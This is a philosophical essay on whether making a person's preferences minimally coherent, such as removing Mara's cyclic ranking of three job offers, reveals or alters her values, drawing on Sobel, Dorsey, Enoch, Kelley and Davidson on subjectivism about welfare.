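# Whether minimal coherence requirements on preferences can be imposed without changing what a person values

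## Preferences, values and coherence: the background

We usually work out what a person values from their attitudes, meaning what they want, like, prefer or judge to be good. This is difficult when the attitudes do not fit together. Mara, for example, is choosing a job. She prefers a research post to a teaching post, the teaching post to a clinic post, and the clinic post to the research post. She would pay up to $300 to exchange the teaching post for the research post, up to $200 to exchange the clinic post for the teaching post, and up to $100 to exchange the research post for the clinic post. She prefers all three to a factory post. No ranking of the first three posts matches all of her preferences. Some philosophers hold that there is no answer to what she values until her attitudes meet a few minimal conditions of coherence, and that imposing these conditions finds her values without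 altering them. Critics reply that whoever imposes the conditions replaces her judgement with their own.

### Preference, valuing and a person's good

A *pro-attitude* is any attitude of favouring something, such as desiring it, liking it, preferring it or judging it good. A *preference* is a comparative pro-attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular agent and compares one thing with another, whereas a desire can have a single object. A partial preference ranks options in one respect, while a total preference ranks them all things considered. Mara could consistently prefer one post for its hours and another for its pay, because those preferences would be partial. Her three preferences among the posts are total ones.

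*Valuing* is the pro-attitude, or pattern of pro-attitudes, that makes something one of a person's values. Not every pro-attitude qualifies. A smoker who is trying to quit may crave a cigarette, but few people would therefore count smoking among his values. Theories differ over which pro-attitude determines what is good for a person. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, the philosopher David Sobel (2017) grants that believing something valuable is one way of valuing it, but doubts that such beliefs could make anything good for the believer. He argues that chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla because he likes it better, and finds it much less plausible that believing it better would make it so. In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dale Dorsey (2021) argues that nothing is good for a person unless that person would value it under the right conditions, and that a pro-attitude short of valuing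 is not enough.

Sobel and Dorsey are both subjectivists. *Subjectivism* here means the view that what is good for a person depends on that person's own pro-attitudes. Much of its appeal comes from Peter Railton's thought, quoted by Sobel, that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it could fail to engage the person at all, even when they were rational and aware. Sobel finds this thought compelling but too contentious to use as a premise, so he begins with matters of taste, where it is hardest to deny that a thing must please someone to benefit them.

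The best option in a set is one that Mara likes at least as much as every other. Between the clinic post and the factory post, the clinic is best. Among research, teaching and clinic, there is no best option, because for each post she prefers some other. If subjectivism is true, this gap in what Mara values is also a gap in what is good for her. An adviser who rejects subjectivism but wants to serve Mara's aims also has no best option to recommend among the three.

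The problem also arises on a larger scale in public policy. On one common view of welfare, people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied, so a government that judges its programmes this way needs those preferences to rank the outcomes. Defenders of this view usually filter or refine people's preferences first, to exclude misinformed and self-defeating ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that problems of paternalism are hard to avoid if someone other than the person concerned chooses the filter.

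### Correcting information and correcting coherence

Subjectivists tend to accept that people's actual attitudes can mislead them. In the standard example, someone wants to drink what is in a glass, reasonably believing it is gin and tonic, when it is actually petrol and tonic. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Subjectivists usually respond with *idealization*, which replaces a person's actual attitudes with those the person would have under improved conditions, such as full information or coherence. If the drinker had known about the petrol, for example, he would not have wanted the drink.

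To determine which improvements a subjectivist may use, Sobel separates substantive idealizations from procedural ones. A substantive idealization requires people to desire whatever is worth desiring, so the verdict depends on whoever decides what that is. A procedural idealization rules out no particular object in advance; his examples are internal coherence and accurate forecasts of what an option would be like. A procedural correction must also bring out the person's own concerns. A rule that counted only the desires a person has on Tuesdays would favour no object over another, but nobody would expect it to reveal what the person cares about. In the petrol case, there is little dispute that correcting the drinker's information meets this requirement, because it serves the drinker's desire for gin.

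From here on, the only correction at issue is making preferences coherent, as distinct from correcting false beliefs. The two can overlap. If Mara learned that the clinic post paid half of what she had supposed, she might stop preferring it to the research post, and her preferences would no longer form a cycle. But her preferences may still form a cycle even if she has made no mistake and knows the pay, the hours, the colleagues and what each working day would be like. In that case, she has no false belief whose removal would obviously help her. Dorsey has argued that both defenders and critics of idealization overlook how different its roles can be. He defends coherence on the ground that it helps to identify what a person values in the first place.

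### Structural rationality

Philosophers use the term *structural rationality* for having attitudes that fit together, whatever those attitudes favour and however the person came by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs conflict regardless of which are true. *Substantive rationality*, by contrast, is responding correctly to reasons. Someone who believes in astrology may have consistent beliefs and still be substantively irrational, because the evidence is against astrology.

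The two assessments require different knowledge. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he has good reason to hold, but they can both see that he should not hold the two together. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about research, teaching or clinical work can see that Mara's preferences are circular. Conversely, John Rawls imagined a man whose wish is to count blades of grass, and such a man might be fully coherent even if something is wrong with his life.

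A *coherence condition* requires attitudes to fit together in a certain way but does not by itself settle what to favour. Mara most plainly breaks the ban on *cyclic preferences* (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). She also breaks *transitivity*, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. *Minimal coherence* is the weakest set of coherence conditions under which there is an answer to what a person values.

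Some philosophers doubt that coherence can be fully separated from judgements about reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, among others, have tried to reduce structural rationality to substantive rationality. On this approach, a set of attitudes is incoherent when it is guaranteed that at least one of them is a wrong response to the person's reasons. If that were right, calling Mara incoherent would imply that she has a preference her reasons do not support. Critics usually reply with cases in which a person's reasons permit each attitude separately. For example, the considerations for and against the three posts might be so evenly balanced that Mara may reasonably prefer either member of any pair. Her reasons would then permit each of her preferences, but the three together would still be incoherent. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) go further and argue that structural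 rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind. The reply looks strong for preferences, since people often have enough reason to go either way.

### What it is for attitudes to cohere

Many different combinations of attitudes are incoherent, and until recently philosophers mostly identified them by intuition. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (Fullhart and Martinez 2023) attempts a general account. Beliefs are satisfied when they are true, and intentions when the person carries them out. A set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied while the person's psychology stays as described. To include preferences, Fullhart and Martinez take preferring one thing to another to involve judging it better, all things considered. Mara then judges research better than teaching, teaching better than clinic, and clinic better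 than research. Every ranking of the three posts, with or without ties, makes at least one of these judgements false, so her preferences are incoherent on this account.

That result depends on assuming that preferences can be true or false. If preferring is more like liking than judging, as in Sobel's ice cream example, there may be no judgement that could be false, and the clash would need another explanation.

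In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Fogal and Risberg offer an account of coherence that applies directly to preferences. Attitudes are coherent to the extent that some support others, and incoherent to the extent that some oppose others. A preference for strawberries over apples neither supports nor opposes a liking for *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*. Because such a pair is neutral rather than coherent, Fogal and Risberg object to defining coherence as the mere absence of conflict. In a three-way cycle, each pair of preferences opposes the third. Mara's preferences for research over teaching and for teaching over clinic together oppose her preference for clinic over research, and the same holds whichever pair one starts from.

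Coherence on this account comes in degrees, and a set can be coherent and incoherent at once. Mara's attitudes are an example once the factory is included. Her preferences for research over teaching and for teaching over the factory together support her preference for research over the factory. Her preferences for teaching over the factory and for the clinic over the factory have similar support. Her whole set simply fails the possible-worlds test, because three of its members cannot be satisfied together. Fogal and Risberg can add that a good part of the set fits together well.

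Neither account would persuade someone who doubts transitivity. Fullhart and Martinez consider only worlds in which the posts form a ranking, so they take for granted that "better than" cannot be circular. Fogal and Risberg suggest testing which attitudes oppose each other by supposing that the person had decisive reason for two of them and asking how this would bear on the third. They assume that decisive reason to prefer research to teaching and teaching to clinic would count heavily against preferring clinic to research, but a doubter would want to know why.

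Cycles can arise even when each preference looks sensible. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip describes a philosopher deciding how to spend a Saturday. He prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, since the article matters and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, since choosing television over the shelter seems callous. But he prefers watching television to writing, since he is tired and nobody is morally required to finish an article. He focuses on a different consideration in each comparison and never looks at all three together. Worsnip bases a rival account of incoherence on cases like this. He holds that attitudes are incoherent when people are disposed to revise them once fully aware of having them, and that this disposition is part of what it is to have the attitudes. If Mara were fully aware of all three of her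 preferences and felt no pressure to change any, Worsnip would conclude that they were weaker than they seemed. They would be desires that each count for something but fall short of all-things-considered preferences. This is a bold conclusion to draw about someone who sincerely reports the contrary, and Worsnip defends it by arguing that any theory of an attitude will sometimes conflict with what people report about themselves.

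### Conditions that forbid combinations

The most widely held view is that a coherence condition forbids a combination of attitudes but leaves open which one to give up. Philosophers call such conditions *wide-scope*. The rival *narrow-scope* reading takes some of the attitudes as given and requires another to match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires her to intend it, while the wide-scope reading also allows her to give up the belief, which is surely the better outcome.

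The narrow-scope reading works even less well for cyclic preferences. On this reading, transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Mara prefers research to teaching, teaching to clinic, and clinic to research. Given the first two preferences, she must prefer research to clinic. Given the last two, she must prefer teaching to research. Given the third and the first, she must prefer clinic to teaching. Together, these three required preferences form a new cycle, the reverse of her old one.

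Defenders of narrow scope have a fair complaint about other cases. Someone who intends to go for a run, believes that this means getting out of bed, and intends to stay in bed can reasonably drop either intention, but cannot reasonably drop the belief just because it is inconvenient. Fogal and Risberg, who reject the wide-scope view as a general theory, explain that each intention, together with the belief, counts against the other intention, while the two intentions together do not count against the belief. Mara's cycle has no such asymmetry, because any two of her preferences count against the third, so its form gives her no reason to give up one before another.

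Mara prefers research to teaching, teaching to clinic, and clinic to research. She could satisfy the ban on cycles by giving up any one of these preferences, so an adviser who points out the cycle has not yet told her to favour any job over another. To tell her which preference to abandon, he needs a further ground, which might be the sums she would pay, what she endorses on reflection, or only his own opinion of the jobs.

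## The argument that coherence belongs to finding out what someone values

Mara has made no mistake of fact, so an adviser who notices that her preferences are circular needs some other reason to correct them. If one of the posts were best for her regardless of what she preferred, he would have an obvious reason, because circular preferences would be poor evidence of which post that was. A subjectivist cannot give this reason, because subjectivists deny that anything is good for Mara independently of her pro-attitudes. David Enoch developed this difficulty into a general objection to idealization in *Why Idealize?* (2005).

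### Enoch's challenge

Enoch compares idealization with looking after a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because a watch in good order is a better guide to the time. This makes sense only because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, then, in Enoch's words as Sobel quotes them, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and nobody would have a reason to charge the battery. Subjectivists think that desires make things good for people, much as the reading of this second watch would determine the time. Yet they still improve desires as if desires tracked an independent value.

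Enoch considers other justifications for idealization and rejects most of them. He grants for the sake of argument that idealized desires match our judgements about what is good for people much better than actual desires do. But many different theories could match those judgements, so he thinks a good match is not enough to recommend one. David Lewis had appealed to our ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is already a value to discover. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly sets out to revise our ordinary concept of value may be able to justify idealization. Sobel observes that many leading subjectivists have presented their theories this way, so Enoch has conceded a good deal.

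Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, since their view is attractive because it connects what is good for people with those people as they are. But relying on actual desires leads to bad verdicts, as when someone wants to drink from a glass of petrol. Relying on idealized desires leads to better verdicts, but in Enoch's view subjectivists do so only to avoid the bad ones, which makes the correction ad hoc.

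### Sobel's reply and its limits

Sobel answers that a correction can track an independent fact without tracking an independent value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester would cleanse the taster's palate between samples, keep the taster equally hungry, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste did not always spoil the same flavour. The tester could do all this with no opinion about which flavour the taster should prefer, because the precautions serve only to get right the facts about what each flavour tastes like to this person. Full information does the same for larger choices by giving people an accurate picture of what each option would be like. Without that picture, Sobel argues, a person's desire is in a sense for the option as they falsely imagine it.

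He also denies that subjectivists must start from actual desires. Railton thought a person's good must be something that would engage them if they were rational and aware. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, need not find it alien. Visitors who ask local people where to eat do not regard the desires they form on hearing the answer as a threat. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig a theory would do so by requiring full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

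Enoch was not persuaded. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again points out that philosophers who take our responses to constitute normative facts usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. In 2005 he had already asked a wide range of philosophers why some desires should count when others do not. He asked this even of Donald Hubin, who counts only intrinsic desires (desires for something for its own sake), and Robert Noggle, who gives priority to desires with which a person identifies, though neither theory exactly idealizes anything. Sobel takes this to show how extreme Enoch's starting point is, because it would give equal authority to every desire a person has, informed or not, including the desire to drink the petrol.

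Sobel seems right that few subjectivists would want that view. Still, Enoch can reasonably expect any theory that counts some attitudes and discounts others to explain the selection by something that motivated the theory. Sobel has such an explanation for requiring information, but it does not extend to requiring coherence. Mara already has an accurate picture of all three posts, so each of her preferences is for the posts as they really are. An adviser who wants to remove the cycle in her preferences needs another justification.

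### Dorsey's argument

Dorsey, in *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), proposed coherence as one of the conditions under which a person's attitudes determine what the person values. He added a second condition, full consideration, in *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism* (2017). Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, explains how Dorsey arrives at them. The part of the argument that leads to coherence has five steps:

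1. What is good for a person cannot be alien to that person.
2. To respect this, a theory must tie a person's good to what the person values, because people can desire things that conflict with their values.
3. The theory must therefore explain what valuing is. According to Dorsey, to value something in the way that matters for one's own good is to believe that it is good for oneself.
4. People's beliefs about their own good can conflict. If every such belief counted as it stands, the theory would imply that a person both values and does not value the same thing.
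5. The theory should therefore identify what a person values with what the person would believe if these beliefs were coherent.

Philosophers call the opening premise the *alienation constraint* or the *resonance constraint*. It draws support from cases in which a person has no interest in something meant to be good for them. If chess bores someone and always would, it is hard to believe that a life of chess would be good for her in itself. The usual form of the constraint requires only that a person have some pro-attitude towards what is good for them. Dorsey requires more, and Kelley traces the extra requirement to the case of a recovering addict who desires the drug but does not value taking it. If any desire were enough, taking the drug would be good for the addict in one respect, and Dorsey finds that view of what is good for him as alienating as one that ignored his attitudes altogether.

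The next step is to narrow valuing to the self-interested kind, which Dorsey calls *prudential*. A person can value many things without thinking that they bear on her own good. Dorsey says that he values the healing of a stranger's broken leg, but not in the self-interested way he values being a philosopher. He identifies prudential valuing with belief partly because desire can fade while valuing remains, as when someone who is burnt out still values work he no longer wants to do.

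Dorsey's example of conflicting beliefs is a man who believes that being a philosopher is good for him, but that the activities that make up being a philosopher, such as studying arguments and writing papers, are not good for him. If valuing something is simply believing it is good for oneself, he values being a philosopher but does not value the activities. But it is plausible that nobody values being a philosopher without valuing those activities. Combined with that principle, the theory implies that he both values being a philosopher and does not value it.

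The argument depends heavily on this linking principle, and similar principles have exceptions. A runner might believe that completing a marathon is good for him but that no single mile of it is. If the man thinks philosophy is worthwhile only because of what philosophers do all day, then his own beliefs conflict. But if he thinks of philosophy as the runner thinks of the marathon, then his beliefs conflict only when someone else adds the linking principle to them.

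If the conflict is the man's own, his beliefs could become coherent in either of two ways that Kelley describes. He could come to believe that both the career and its activities are good for him, in which case he values being a philosopher, or he could stop believing that the career is good for him, in which case he doesn't. Coherence permits both outcomes, so Dorsey's theory determines whether he values being a philosopher only if there is a fact about which outcome he would reach.

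Mara's preferences raise the same problem if they are beliefs about which post would be better for her. If a post is better for her whenever she believes it is, then research is better for her than teaching, teaching is better than the clinic, and the clinic is better than research. But if "better for her" is transitive, research must also be better for her than the clinic. A theory that treats all her beliefs as true therefore contradicts itself, though again only given a linking principle, here the transitivity of betterness. On Dorsey's argument, an adviser who asks what she would believe if she were coherent is trying to find out what she values, because he cannot tell from her beliefs as they stand. He has not yet offered any opinion about the posts.

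### Two places for a correction

A subjectivist theory can use idealization in two ways. It can say that what is good for people depends on the values they would have if they were, for example, fully informed and fully rational, rather than on their actual values. Or it can say that what is good for people depends on their actual values, and use idealized conditions to explain what it is to have those values. In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey rejects the first option and defends the second, because "only idealized judgments properly characterize a person's actual values".

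Many people want idealization to do more than Dorsey allows. According to the essay *On the limits of idealized values*, a main aim of idealization is to let us question what we should value and to allow that we might get the answer wrong. That aim calls for a right answer that can differ from a person's present attitudes. Dorsey's theory also allows some difference, since people can be wrong about what they value when their beliefs conflict. But it gives no authority to values that a person would acquire only by becoming wiser or better informed in general.

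A theory can move idealization from its account of a person's good to its account of valuing without changing its verdicts about what is good for her. A reforming subjectivist could hold that valuing something is simply believing it good for oneself, and that people's good depends on what they would value if they were coherent. If coherence were the only condition, Dorsey would hold that valuing something is being such that one would believe it good for oneself if one were coherent, and that people's good depends on what they actually value. On both views, a post is good for Mara if and only if she would believe it good for her if her beliefs were coherent.

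The reformer and Dorsey disagree about what Mara valued before the adviser's correction. The reformer thinks her values were circular and the correction replaced them, while Dorsey thinks it revealed values she already had. So the claim that coherence leaves a person's values unchanged rests entirely on Dorsey's account of valuing. He needs evidence about valuing itself to support that account, because the verdicts about Mara's good cannot support one account over the other.

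A comparison with dispositions shows how Dorsey could be right and how he could be wrong. A glass is fragile now if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. What it would do after being tempered tells us little about how fragile it is now, because tempering changes the glass. Dorsey needs becoming coherent to be like striking the glass, not tempering it. Sometimes it plausibly is. If someone points out to the would-be philosopher that he dislikes everything philosophers do, and he immediately says that he only ever liked the idea of being one, his reply tells us about the attitude he already had. But if he gives up the belief after months of persuasion, we have much less reason to think that he never valued the career. And if Mara looks at her cycle and is not inclined to give up any one preference in particular, the ranking she eventually adopts may well be new.

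### The condition of full consideration

Dorsey's other condition deals with a different mistake. Suppose a woman believes that being a philosopher is good for her because she expects it to bring fame and fortune. Her beliefs about her own good do not conflict. But if she knew what the career was really like, she would no longer believe that it was good for her, and it seems wrong to say that she values being a philosopher. Kelley therefore includes both conditions in the full theory, which says that a thing is good for a person if and only if they would believe it good for them once their beliefs about their own good were coherent and they had fully considered all the relevant ways the thing might be.

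Brown points out in *A Plea for Prudence* that Dorsey argues in a 2021 book for only half of this biconditional, that something is good for a person only if the person values it. Dorsey has some sympathy for the other half, that valuing something is enough to make it good for the person. A coherence condition matters on either version, since both need an account of what the person values.

Full consideration goes beyond minimal coherence, because even without any correction, the woman who expects fame values being a philosopher. We may think this is the wrong answer to what she values, but changing it requires facts about philosophy, since her beliefs already fit together. The best justification for the full-consideration clause is the one Sobel gives for information, that the career she values is a career as she falsely imagines it.

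The two clauses can work together. If the man whose beliefs conflict considered the career fully, he might, for instance, remember how much he had enjoyed a long argument with a friend and come to think that the activities were good for him after all. Full consideration would then settle which of his beliefs to revise. It can't help Mara in this way, because she has already considered the posts fully and her preferences still form a cycle. To find her values, we have to rely on the coherence clause alone.

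Because the clauses have separate justifications, someone could accept the coherence clause without the other. That person would have to say that the woman values being a philosopher, even though it would disappoint her. Although this is an awkward claim about what is good for her, it is an ordinary one about what she values, since people often value something until they find out what it is like.

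### Whether the move answers Enoch

Dorsey can deny the assumption behind the charge that idealization is ad hoc. Enoch imagines a subjectivist who starts with people's actual attitudes, dislikes the results and turns to better attitudes. For Dorsey, people's good depends on their actual values throughout, which is the connection Enoch thought subjectivists should want. The watch analogy is also somewhat weaker here. Even if the time were whatever the watch showed, we would still have to work out what it showed, which could be hard.

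But Enoch's question to Hubin and Noggle applies here too. If valuing is what a person would believe under certain conditions, why those conditions? Kelley reports that the theory requires full consideration because it would otherwise have an implausible implication about the woman who expects fame. Enoch rejected this kind of answer when subjectivists gave it about a person's good. Dorsey also claims that long-running projects can be better for people than the extent to which they value them would suggest. Brown has a similar worry about this claim, that Dorsey is tailoring a subjectivist theory to intuitions that support an objective one.

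A better defence of coherence is that without it, the theory gives contradictory verdicts, which even someone with no intuitions about philosophers or jobs has a reason to avoid. The adviser also needs to think only that there are facts about what Mara values, not that there is a value independent of her. These facts are about her psychology, so a subjectivist can accept them.

Even so, a contradiction shows only that a theory has to change, not that it should consult a more coherent version of the person. If the hands of the watch that makes it the time it is showed three o'clock while its digital display showed five, it could not be both times. We could say either that the time is whatever the watch would show once a watchmaker had made the two agree, or that there is no correct time until they agree. The second response is also available in Mara's case. A theory could avoid the contradiction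 without correcting her preferences by holding that she values research, teaching and clinical work more than factory work, and that there is no further fact about how she ranks the three.

Dorsey's argument therefore has a gap between its last two steps. To close it, he would need to show that people with conflicting beliefs have determinate values which the conflict hides. This is believable of the would-be philosopher, who sees at once that he only liked the idea. It is a much bolder claim about everyone whose beliefs conflict, and the contradiction itself doesn't support it. Moving the correction into the definition of valuing answers Enoch's charge that the correction must presuppose an independent value. But a critic can still ask whether coherence is part of valuing, since the definition only assumes that it is.

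### Coherent beliefs and no values

Kelley's own objection concerns people whose beliefs are coherent. Kelley's example is Felicity, a philosophy professor who became convinced in a graduate seminar that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Kelley calls such people *welfare nihilists*. After the seminar, Felicity marries someone kind with whom she is exceptionally happy, raises children who love her, becomes an expert pianist and publishes widely. She dies painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Almost anyone would say that much of this was good for her. But she believed that none of it was, and she would have kept that belief however much she considered it. She had no beliefs about what was good for her that could conflict, so Dorsey's theory implies that nothing benefited her after the seminar.

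The theory has the same problem with harm. Mallory attended a similar seminar and then spent the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors tortured her daily. If something is bad for a person only when she would believe it to be bad for her, the torture was not bad for Mallory. Together, the two cases imply that Felicity's life after she became a nihilist went no better for her than Mallory's went for Mallory. Kelley thinks this comparison would trouble even readers who are suspicious of claims that a life is good or bad in absolute terms.

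A defender might doubt that Felicity is possible, on the grounds that nobody marries and raises a family without believing that any of it is good for them. Kelley replies that she could want pleasure for its own sake and expect a family to bring it. That desire and expectation are enough to explain her behaviour. There are also real cases, such as Bart Streumer, who argues that all normative judgements are false. It would be strange if his life had stopped going well or badly for him as a result.

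Another reply is to strengthen the conditions until Felicity gives up her nihilism, for instance by asking what she would believe if she were fully informed and fully rational. Kelley argues that no plausible set of conditions will help. If full information covers only what her marriage and her music are like, she already has it. If it also includes the fact that they are good for her, she would come to believe that they are, but her belief would then track a value that did not depend on it. Enoch said a subjectivist could not use that kind of rationale.

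In a related objection, Eden Lin pointed out that newborn babies can fare well or badly although they have no beliefs about what is good for them. Dorsey replies that what is good for a creature must stand in a suitable relation to it, and that this relation is valuing for creatures that can value things but something else for babies. Kelley points out that this reply cannot help with Felicity, because she can form beliefs about her own good and has done so.

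Felicity's case shows that coherence does not guarantee a credible answer to what someone values. She passes the coherence test trivially, because every ban on combinations of beliefs permits having no beliefs. The problem comes from Dorsey's claim that valuing is believing. If valuing consisted in loving and enjoying things, Felicity would clearly have values, and an adviser could ask whether they were coherent.

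A subjectivist could give up the claim about belief, but this would weaken the argument for coherence, because the contradiction came from the beliefs. If Mara's preferences are likings, which cannot be true or false, a theory can describe them without contradicting itself, unless liking one thing more than another has to be transitive. Her own attitudes seem to show that it does not.

*Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare* (2022) gives Dorsey's side a reply. It argues that judgements about one's own good are among the components of typical desires. If so, Felicity's desires for her family and her music already contain the judgements that she denies in her philosophy. Her nihilism then conflicts with judgements she makes every day, so she is not the coherent nihilist Kelley describes. She could restore coherence by giving up the nihilism, in which case a great deal would be good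 for her, or by giving up the judgements, in which case nothing would. The coherence clause would apply to her after all, but whether she had a good life would depend on how she resolved the conflict.

Felicity's case also casts doubt on the step from desire to valuing. The recovering addict shows that desiring something is not enough to make it good for a person. This does not show that valuing is necessary, because the example doesn't address other pro-attitudes, such as enjoyment and love. To show that valuing is necessary, Dorsey would need a person who enjoys or loves something without believing it good for them, and for whom it is intuitively not good. Felicity enjoys and loves many things without believing any of them good for her, but most people have the intuition that they are good for her. Her life does not violate the usual form of the alienation constraint either, since she is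 hardly alienated from a marriage that makes her exceptionally happy.

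## Telling incoherence from conflict, and why incoherence obscures values

Dorsey's argument works only if people whose attitudes conflict have values that the conflict hides. Before asking whether this is true of Mara, an adviser needs to know what kind of conflict she has. Many people who go back and forth over a decision are not incoherent, and an adviser who tried to make them more coherent would be changing them for no good reason.

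### Five conditions that look alike

Someone who cannot settle on a job might have contradictory value judgements, cyclic preferences, ambivalence, a gap in her preferences, or preferences that change over time or between settings.

Contradictory judgements are the plainest kind of incoherence. A nurse might believe that promotion would be good for her and also believe that it would not. In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) thinks this is possible as long as she never puts the two beliefs together. She may rely on one at work and the other at home, but she cannot knowingly believe that promotion both would and would not be good for her. One of her beliefs must be false, so they need repair.

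Mara's preferences form a cycle. Each concerns a different pair of posts, so she could choose easily if only two posts were ever on offer. She needs to repair her preferences only if she has to rank all three.

Ambivalence is different. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, call people ambivalent when they want something, also want its opposite, and do not judge either to be better. An engineer is ambivalent, for example, if she wants to take a post abroad because the work is exciting, wants not to take it because her parents are old, and does not judge either choice to be better. The recovering addict is not ambivalent if he judges it best to abstain, because he has taken a side, and someone who doesn't care is not ambivalent either. Tossing a coin would not end the engineer's ambivalence, since she could go abroad and still be in two minds about it.

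Feldman and Hazlett argue that both of her desires can be fitting, because going abroad would be good in one way and bad in another. Going abroad could not be both best and not best, but she has not judged what is best, so her attitudes do not need correcting. Her ambivalence also need not come from overlooking some of the considerations. Someone wondering whether to have a child can keep every consideration in mind and remain ambivalent.

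Frank Jackson argued that some apparent conflicts of this kind are not conflicts. A man would like wine with dinner, but then he could not mark his students' logic exercises. Jackson thinks the man ranks marking the exercises above having the wine, and having the wine above doing neither. Feldman and Hazlett reply that this may be true of someone who has made up his mind, but that it gives no reason to attribute a hidden ranking to someone who hasn't.

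A person has a gap when they neither prefer one option to another nor are indifferent between them. A school leaver who has never compared surveying with pharmacy, for example, may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. This violates completeness, which decision theorists often assume, but none of his attitudes oppose each other. Ambivalent people also have gaps, but theirs come from wanting both things. Neither condition needs repair.

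People's preferences also change with time and circumstance. A teacher who preferred the classroom to the office at twenty-five may prefer the office at forty, and someone may prefer company on holiday and solitude at work. Davidson separates inconsistency over time from inconsistency at a single time, and finds only the second deeply puzzling. An adviser could easily confuse the two. If he asked Mara about one pair of posts in each of three monthly meetings, her answers might form a cycle only because she had changed her mind. To check, he would have to ask about the first pair again after the last.

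The adviser could also explain away the incoherence by calling it ambivalence. The philosopher Eric Wiland points out that we can often interpret people who seem inconsistent as merely ambivalent, which is no failure of rationality. He worries that if we can always do this, we may have little room left to call anyone irrational. Thagard and Nisbett argue in *Rationality and Charity* that strong rules against finding people irrational are likely to keep us from understanding what they do. They prefer a moderate rule that evidence can override. In Mara's case, the evidence is that she would pay to make an exchange in each comparison. She seems to have taken a side every time, which an ambivalent person has not done. If the adviser insisted that she only had mixed feelings, he would be replacing her report with his own view of her.

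### Three reasons why incoherence leaves values unclear

There may be no best option, as with Mara's three posts, but her attitudes are still clear because we know how she compares each pair and how much each exchange is worth to her.

Incoherent attitudes also support opposite predictions and opposite advice. One of the nurse's beliefs suggests that she will apply for promotion and the other that she won't. What Mara does may depend on the order in which she considers the posts. If she compares teaching with the clinic first, she will rule out the clinic and then choose research over teaching. If she compares research with teaching first, she will rule out teaching and then choose the clinic over research. Worsnip expects the same of the philosopher whose preferences about his Saturday form a cycle. The philosopher rules out volunteering in favour of his article, puts volunteering out of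 his mind, then compares the article with television and chooses television. He may value one of the three most, but his choice is poor evidence of which.

Davidson had a more radical reason. He held that we can attribute attitudes to people only if those attitudes are largely coherent. If he is right, there is no fact about what a person thinks or wants once their attitudes are incoherent enough.

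### Davidson on interpretation

According to Davidson, whether an attitude counts as the belief that it is about to rain depends on its connections with events in the world and with the person's other attitudes. If someone wanted to stay dry but had no tendency to take an umbrella or do anything else about the rain, we would doubt that she had this belief. Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* gives a logical example. To think that Harry is a bachelor, Andy must also think that Harry is a man and that he is not married.

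So nobody can work out another person's attitudes one at a time. At the start, an interpreter does not know what the person's words mean, what she believes or what she wants, and evidence about any of these depends on assumptions about the others. Davidson thinks the interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the person is largely coherent and that most of her beliefs are true. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. The assumed coherence includes logical consistency and, for preferences and actions, roughly the consistency that decision theory describes.

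This might show only that we could never find out what a very incoherent person thought. But Davidson also holds that an attitude's connections with other attitudes help make it the attitude it is, so a creature whose states lacked most of these connections would have no beliefs or preferences.

He adds that this is a matter of degree. The more extreme the irrationality we attribute to someone, the less clear it becomes how to describe any of her attitudes, including those that seemed in order. There is no short list of principles that everyone must satisfy, and no set number of violations at which a person stops having attitudes.

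Davidson discusses a cycle much like Mara's. A renter prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because the extra $200 seems slight each time. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because an extra $400 is too much. When he is told that this is irrational, he replies that the standard is not his. He says he would take the large house if all three were available, since he prefers the small one to it only when there is no medium one. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining what is wrong with this. He concludes that he should never have tried to persuade the renter to accept decision theory, because everyone already subscribes to its principles, so people who violate them are violating their own standards.

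If so, an adviser who objects to Mara's cycle is holding her to her own standard. But Davidson's argument shows only that anyone with preferences must conform to such principles most of the time, and he warns against putting much weight on his particular examples. Someone whose preferences were almost always transitive would be easy to interpret, even if she did not accept that they must always be.

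The argument also doesn't show that Mara's values are indeterminate. Her incoherence is limited to three preferences, and the rest of her attitudes make good sense. Davidson needs those three preferences to be determinate, because otherwise there would be no inconsistency to diagnose. Mara's behavior would have to be much stranger for there to be no fact about what she values. Suppose she paid for an exchange and immediately paid to reverse it, described the same post as both solitary and crowded, and applied for none of the jobs she said she wanted. We would then start to doubt that she had any preferences about jobs.

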